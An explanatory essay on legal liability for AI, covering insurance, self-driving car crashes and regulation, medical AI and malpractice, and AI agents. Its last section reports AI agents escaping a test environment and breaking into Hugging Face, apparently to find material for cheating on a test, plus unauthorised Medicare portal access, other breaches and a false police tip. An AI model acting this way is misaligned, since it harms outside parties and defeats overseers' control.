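Neither negligence nor strict liability deters a company that has too little to lose. Suppose that a start-up with $2 million in assets sells a system with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 million disaster. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a $50,000 precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying. But the company can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $2,000 a year, and it saves money by taking the risk.

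Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the whole disaster would charge the start-up at least $100,000 a year without the precaution and much less with it, so the start-up would buy the precaution. The insurer would have to be able to tell whether the precaution works. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts also award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters too large to insure, so that companies pay for those risks while they still can.

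Some insurers are instead moving to limit their cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI claims from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warned insurance brokers that the new product liability act could leave businesses with gaps in their cover.

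Insurers have a good reason to be cautious, because copies of one model can all fail together. If each of the 100 hospitals has an independent one in 1,000 chance of a $10 million claim each year, an insurer covering all of them expects to pay $1 million a year and will almost never face more than two claims in the same year. If the harm always comes from a flaw that affects every hospital at once, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion bill. It would need to hold far more capital and would charge higher premiums as a result.

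An exclusion doesn't cancel the hospital's debt to the family. A large hospital may be able to pay from its reserves, but a small supplier may go bankrupt. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation funds, preferably not financed from public revenue, for victims who cannot recover the money from anyone. When the German parliament passed its act, it also made a non-binding request that the government examine a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

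## Road vehicles and the driver who was meant to be watching

Most countries make motorists insure themselves against injuring others, so a person hit by a car can usually find someone able to pay. But traffic law and motor insurance are both designed for cars with drivers. When software steers, legislators and juries have to decide whether, and for how long, the person in the driving seat still counts as the driver.

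### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineers' standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects the car |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over when the car signals |
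| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing while the system drives |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Up to Level 2, the person at the wheel is legally the driver and is generally responsible for a crash as if she had been steering. At Level 3, responsibility can shift during a journey. At Level 4, there may be nobody in the car to blame, so people look to the company that built or runs it.

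The levels describe what designers intend a car to do, not how well it does it. In 2018 Uber was developing a car to drive itself along mapped routes without human help. Because the system was unfinished, its operator had to watch the road as closely as the driver of a Level 2 car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's only occupant was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take control in an emergency.

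The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
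| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as she takes over | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking steadily towards the car's path. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and their operators had encountered people doing so.

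Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software braked hard only if this would prevent a collision altogether, not if it would only reduce the speed of impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle the emergencies that this design did not cover.

Uber's modified Volvo came with factory emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its own system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they may be optimistic. Uber later resolved the interference by changing its radar frequency and ran both systems together.

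### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that Vasquez had been streaming a television show and looked down for about a third of the time the vehicle was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's light regulation and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had no safety division and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators.

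Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Polk (2019), a county attorney, reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. She wrote in a March 2019 letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide but pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyers disputed the account of her phone use, saying she had been reading Uber's work messages while the show played on another phone. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

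Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone only partly fits this outcome. Vasquez neglected a simple and vital duty, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. But Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people would monitor it and whether anyone would supervise them, and no one at the company faced charges for those decisions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A year later, another driver looked away from the road and crashed, and this time a jury held the manufacturer, Tesla, partly responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Level 2 system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

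Tesla had a strong argument that McGee was to blame. He admitted that he had not been looking at the road, and he had pressed the accelerator to override Autopilot's 45 mph limit there. The victims' own experts accepted that he might have crashed even without Autopilot.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence against Tesla. In three months of ownership, McGee received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was inattentive. He could often restore it within moments by stopping and shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this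 two-lane county road. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but did not sound a warning or use its emergency brakes.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury consider defective design and failure to warn. She reasoned that McGee's admission did not make him solely responsible, especially as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought drivers might struggle to find the warnings in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

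Tesla's marketing mattered mainly to the punitive damages, as the law firm WSHB explains from the defence side. Tesla had claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think Elon Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. The marketing evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence on driver monitoring, which included Tesla's record of McGee's own behaviour.

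In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, the driver, 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was ordered to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums total $42.6 million, which is Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla did not owe the rest. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately before the trial. Without the punitive damages, the victims would have depended on an individual motorist for two-thirds of their compensation.

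Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July three states' attorneys general asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Applied to Tesla's share of compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the whole award to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would impose a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. On 9 November Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No decision had appeared by early December. Even if the verdict survives, other juries need not follow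 it, and two California juries cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible for a crash before it happens, instead of leaving the question to a jury. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise cars that can drive themselves "safely and legally". The person sitting in a position to control such a car while it drives itself, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or hits someone.

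Her immunity covers only the way the car drives. She still counts as the driver for other purposes, so she can be guilty of being drunk in charge of it, and she remains liable for unpaid tolls and for where she leaves it parked. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

The law firm SHMA explains that a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives. If the car needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it. The regulator can fine these companies or restrict their cars. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime for the company and may be one for the senior managers involved, but a fatal software error does not by itself make anyone guilty of a crime.

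Victims do not have to wait for any of this, because a separate 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay first when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The user-in-charge rules did not take effect when the Act passed, and the government has been aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

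### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided a qualified person, the technical supervisor, is available. The supervisor does not drive the vehicle or watch it continuously. If the vehicle meets an obstacle it can't pass without breaking its rules, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves or rejects. The supervisor must also be able to switch the vehicle off remotely.

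Under German law, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable to victims, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. Liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million per accident when an automated system was driving, twice the usual limit. A supervisor who carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre could be prosecuted for negligent injury or homicide. The company could not be prosecuted, because German criminal law punishes only individuals, though regulators can fine companies. A modestly paid supervisor could therefore face prosecution for a danger that the manufacturer created.

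### California and its driverless taxis

When driverless taxis began operating in California, police had no practical way to ticket them. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to cite. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The state's motor vehicle department can use the notice as evidence to investigate the company and restrict or suspend its permit, but the notice is not itself a fine.

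Losing a permit can cost a company far more than a traffic fine. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later abandoned the taxi business. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report about the crash.

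| Scheme | Who pays the victim first | Who may face punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car's insurer | The authorised company or licensed operator, mainly through the regulator; managers who hide safety information |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer, regardless of fault | A careless supervisor or other individual; companies through regulatory fines |
| California | Nobody automatically; the victim claims against the company or its insurer, and a permit requires $5 million of cover | The company, mainly through its permit |

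On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But this comparison starts when the child appeared, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. Federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

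The other incident occurred on 12 January, and the NTSB examined it after a series of complaints that Waymo taxis in Austin, Texas, had passed stopped school buses. It reported that the car had sent a remote worker a question about whether a bus had its signals on, and that it drove past after the worker wrongly answered no. Under the German scheme, a supervisor who made this mistake might be held personally responsible. In California the notice would go to the company, which is better placed to improve the question, the video and the worker's training.

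### The moment of handover

With a Level 2 system, there is no legal handover, because the driver is responsible throughout. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the Chevrolet. At 62 mph, that left about 46 metres. Even with brakes as good as the Uber car's, a driver who took one second to react would have hit the Chevrolet at about 47 mph. The alert came too late to be useful, so it matters a great deal whether the car had kept McGee attentive earlier.

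The law on Level 3 vehicles has to allow for a driver who was entitled to look away. In Britain the car must issue a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take over, and she keeps her immunity until a set transition period ends. International rules for automated driving in motorway lanes generally allow at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. At 70 mph it travels about 310 metres in that time. A driver who was absorbed in a film can grab the wheel within ten seconds but may still not know which lane is clear.

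British law protects her in two further ways. If she fails to take over, she is not liable for offences that result from the car breaching its safety requirements for that situation. If she does take over, she is not guilty of an offence caused by the car's earlier driving unless her own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". If the car had entered a bend too fast and she took the wheel half a second before it hit a cyclist, a fair court would count how little time she had among those circumstances.

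However, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The evidence will usually be in the car's data, and the company holding it may be the one blamed if she is not. An independent duty to preserve and disclose those records is therefore as important to her as the immunity.

German law is stricter with drivers at Level 3. They may take their attention off the road, but they must take over without undue delay when the car signals or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer drive safely. A driver reading an email could be at fault for missing a danger that the car never signalled.

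No rule about blame will make every driver respond in time. If 100,000 cars each issue one demand a week for the driver to take over, and drivers miss 1% of them, there will be about 52,000 missed demands a year. The car must therefore be able to stop safely without the driver. A car that cannot do this is closer to Level 2, and its driver should never have been told that she could look away.

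## Medicine and the clinician who signs off

Most medical AI makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a doctor, who must keep supervising it, whereas the driver of a Level 3 car can look away from the road. If a patient is harmed and sues, the doctor is usually among the first defendants. A court then asks whether she met the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in her specialty would have done in the same circumstances.

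### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was right | The patient does well and has no claim | The patient suffers harm and may sue |
| The advice was wrong | The patient suffers harm and may sue | The patient does well and has no claim |

In the two cases that can end in court, the doctor's liability depends mainly on whether the treatment she gave was ordinary practice. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) gives the example of a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses software to recommend a chemotherapy dose. If the software wrongly recommends the usual dose and the doctor gives it, the doctor is probably not liable, because other competent doctors would have given it too. She probably is liable if she follows a wrong recommendation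 to give a much higher dose.

The same rule applies when she rejects good advice. If she overrides a correct recommendation, she is probably not liable if she gives the usual dose, but probably liable if she gives the higher one. Price and colleagues therefore concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI is to confirm what a doctor already planned to do.

That can be bad for patients. Suppose the usual dose harms eight patients in 100 and the software's unusual dose would harm five. A doctor who follows the software spares three people, but the five she harms can say that she departed from ordinary practice, which the eight harmed by the usual dose could not say.

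### How ignoring the software could become the risk

The standard of care changes as doctors change what they do. If most cancer specialists came to follow the software's doses, a doctor who followed a wrong one could argue in her defence that most of them would have done the same. She would probably gain this protection well before anyone could blame her for ignoring the software. Many American courts accept the practice of a "respectable minority" of doctors, and English courts accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, if it has a logical basis. For some years, a doctor might therefore be safe from liability whether she followed the software or not.

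Courts can also decide that a whole profession's usual practice is inadequate. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight, an argument close to Hand's reasoning about precautions. Other courts have rarely followed the decision, but a patient could use the same argument against a hospital that had cheap, accurate scan-reading software and did not use it.

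Medical Economics (2025) reported on focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many thought it would become part of it. If courts made it risky to ignore the software, doctors would have less reason to work without it and might lose the skill to notice its mistakes, as the Polish endoscopists may have begun to.

### What mock jurors think

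American juries often decide whether a doctor was careless, and lawyers settling a case try to predict what a jury would do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the cancer example on American adults in March 2020. The software recommended either the usual dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient always suffered harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

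*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
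|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the high dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the usual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' second rating as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Under traditional malpractice law, the doctor in the third row should be much safer from liability than the one in the second, because she gave the usual dose. In 2020 the American public slightly preferred the doctor who had accepted the high dose, and the later samples showed no significant difference between the two. The doctor whose dose was neither the usual one nor the one the software recommended received the worst ratings.

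Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The two American surveys do not support this. The gap between accepting and rejecting advice to give the usual dose fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, but the surveys used separate samples, so the drop is weak evidence that attitudes changed.

The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the public and rated accepting the advice about the same whatever dose it recommended. But 248 doctors from four academic hospitals are a small sample, and few of them may have had an expert witness's experience.

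Radiologists face a different problem, because software may find something on a scan that they missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and co-authors asked more than 1,300 people to judge hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when they were told nothing about AI. Half did when the software had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when it had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

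The jurors had some reason to be harsher, since the radiologist had received a warning. But they saw only the one warning that turned out to be right. If 200 of 10,000 scans showed a bleed, software that flagged 90% of the bleeds and 5% of the other scans would produce 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false. A juror who doesn't know how often flags are false may think that only a careless doctor would disagree with the software.

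When both the software and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the software's "all clear" results were wrong reduced the share whose verdict favored the patient from a half to a third.

A radiologist may also protect herself from liability by reading the scan before she sees the software's answer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of a study published in March 2026, gave 282 people the brain case in which the software correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she had also read it beforehand. The patient's injury was the same in both versions. Nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the software also misses the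 bleed (AJMC, 2026).

Reading every scan twice and giving in to the software both take time. Researcher Grayson Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists who fear disagreeing with AI will order more follow-up tests, which will cause patients anxiety and cost them money.

### Few real cases

Researchers rely on mock jurors partly because there are so few real cases. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. No reported decision appears to have settled whether a doctor was careless to follow or reject a machine-learning system's advice.

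The hospital's position is just as untested. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence may not apply. A patient may still be able to sue the hospital if it presented the doctor as its own. The patient might also argue that the hospital chose its software carelessly, much as a hospital can be liable for hiring an incompetent surgeon. But opaque software is harder to check, and courts may hesitate to demand an investigation that few hospitals could carry out.

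### Software the FDA leaves alone

A court may give some weight to whether a regulator has examined the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but in 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support programs from its authority. To qualify, a program must:

- not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
- work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines;
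- support a clinician's decision with recommendations rather than direct it;
- let the clinician review the basis for a recommendation herself, so that she does not mainly rely on it.

In non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) explains how it applies these conditions. Software that reads scans is always a device. Software for an urgent decision does not meet the last condition, because the clinician has too little time to review its reasoning and automation bias grows under pressure. The FDA would not enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It would regulate the same program if the prediction were for trouble within 24 hours. The triage model that scored the man with the torn aorta would therefore probably count as a device.

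For less urgent decisions, the last condition is hard for learned systems to meet because of how they work. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe the general method, the data and the validation results in plain language. This description helps a doctor judge whether the software suits her patients, but it may not explain why a particular patient got a particular score. The recommendation that software flag missing or unexpected data is more useful, since a flag might alert her to an incomplete record.

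The guidance is also looser than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, the FDA now asks for less detail about the method and will tolerate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Doctors don't have to read through pointless alternatives, but they have less to compare the recommendation with. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* says the FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment.

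In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking about medical devices that use generative AI, and by November it had received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The FDA proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). European aviation regulators consider the same two factors.

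### Changing a model after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety. This could delay or discourage improvements to a model that its supplier retrains every few months. Since 2022 the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

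A plan that tested only average accuracy could allow a change like the one that made the army's model worse at recognising water tankers. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to commit in advance to testing the most important conditions separately, including rare ones.

### Suing the maker of a reviewed device

FDA review can also affect whether a patient may sue the manufacturer. A federal statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices, and a successful injury claim under state law can count as such a requirement. The scope of this bar depends on the type of review.

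| Type of review | What the FDA examines | Injury claims against the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, known as 510(k) | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already sold | Generally allowed, after *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) |
| De novo classification | Whether a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device is reasonably safe and effective | The Supreme Court has not decided |
| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective | Mostly barred, after *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), unless the maker broke a federal requirement |
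| None, because the software is not a device | Nothing | This statute does not bar them |

The FDA cleared almost all AI devices on the American market, and by 2024 only three had premarket approval. Most makers therefore cannot use FDA review to block a claim, though a patient must still persuade the court that the software is a product and that it was defective.

### Denials that need a human decision

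Some laws require a person to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. Insurers can still let software approve requests, which makes sense because a mistaken approval costs money but doesn't leave a patient without necessary care.

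California's SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a file could hardly have considered the patient's history, and so would break the law, but the state would need the insurer's records to prove it. The law also does not cover every plan, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and private Medicare plans.

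In the pending case *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer used a prediction tool called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that doctors had recommended. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue, partly because the policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not determine whether the allegations were true.

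### Diagnosis and prescribing without a signature

A few systems already act without a clinician's approval. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and decides whether the patient needs a specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the images. In the main trial it detected about 87% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without. At those rates, if 240 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss about 31 of them and send about 76 others to a specialist unnecessarily. The task suits automation because a false alarm leads only to another examination, and repeated screening may catch some of the missed cases. The manufacturer carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes, so the doctor who orders the test does not have to answer for the system's reading.

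Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, and a doctor must have written the original prescription. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software continued alone. If they found no dangerous mistakes in those 250, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals, so later checks matter more than the initial review. Illinois took the opposite approach in mental health, prohibiting AI therapy in a 2025 law.

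Patients can also bypass the doctor by asking a general-purpose chatbot. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart medicine. Under the American learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who are expected to pass on what matters. That arrangement fails if a patient follows a chatbot's advice without consulting the doctor. Etkin and Joralemon think ordinary malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients whether they are following such advice, which would make a doctor answerable for failing to discover it.

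## AI agents that act without approval of each step

An AI agent chooses its own intermediate actions, so the person who gives it a task may not know what to ask about, whereas a doctor can ask a patient whether he has been following a chatbot's advice. The triage model could harm a patient only by giving him the wrong score, but an agent with a browser and a company's passwords could delete records, send messages, spend money or access someone else's computer. The person who set the task may not have ordered, foreseen or seen the action that causes the harm.

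Small risks also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per job, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm. About 2% of jobs will then cause serious harm, or about 20 a day at a company that runs 1,000 such jobs daily, though nobody could predict which ones or how.

### Three sets of intrusions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* puts their number at about 700, citing the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. At ten seconds per action, a person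 would have needed about 49 hours to approve them all. The investigators believe the agents were looking for material to help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five of its customers' datasets and no other customer content.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried it out. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after it ended, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That may be accurate, but it does not settle whether people at OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

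An earlier intrusion came to light only afterwards. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching Australian spending on medicines met access restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It got into non-public parts of the site and retrieved system files (Edison, 2026, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*). OpenAI said it had not authorised these actions and had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records.

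OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion in August but did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The message went to a public inbox. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian parliamentarians in October.

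Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and that one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim but did not sue. Its chief executive said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Fifteen states were demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026)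 issued a subpoena on 24 August.

On 29 September the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A private claimant under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and the agents did not attack the group. The group says it had to divert resources to explaining the attack to regulators and the public. That argument has some chance, because California's supreme court accepted a similar kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023.

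The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It doesn't have to prove intent, but it would have to show that the companies misled consumers or were likely to injure them. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this ban.

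FTC chair Andrew Ferguson says he avoids treating AI tools as people. He reasons in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That is sensible, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's agents, which did something nobody had told them to do.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, though not all of these were attacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a comparison close to Hand's test for negligence. OpenAI replied that the suit singles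 it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

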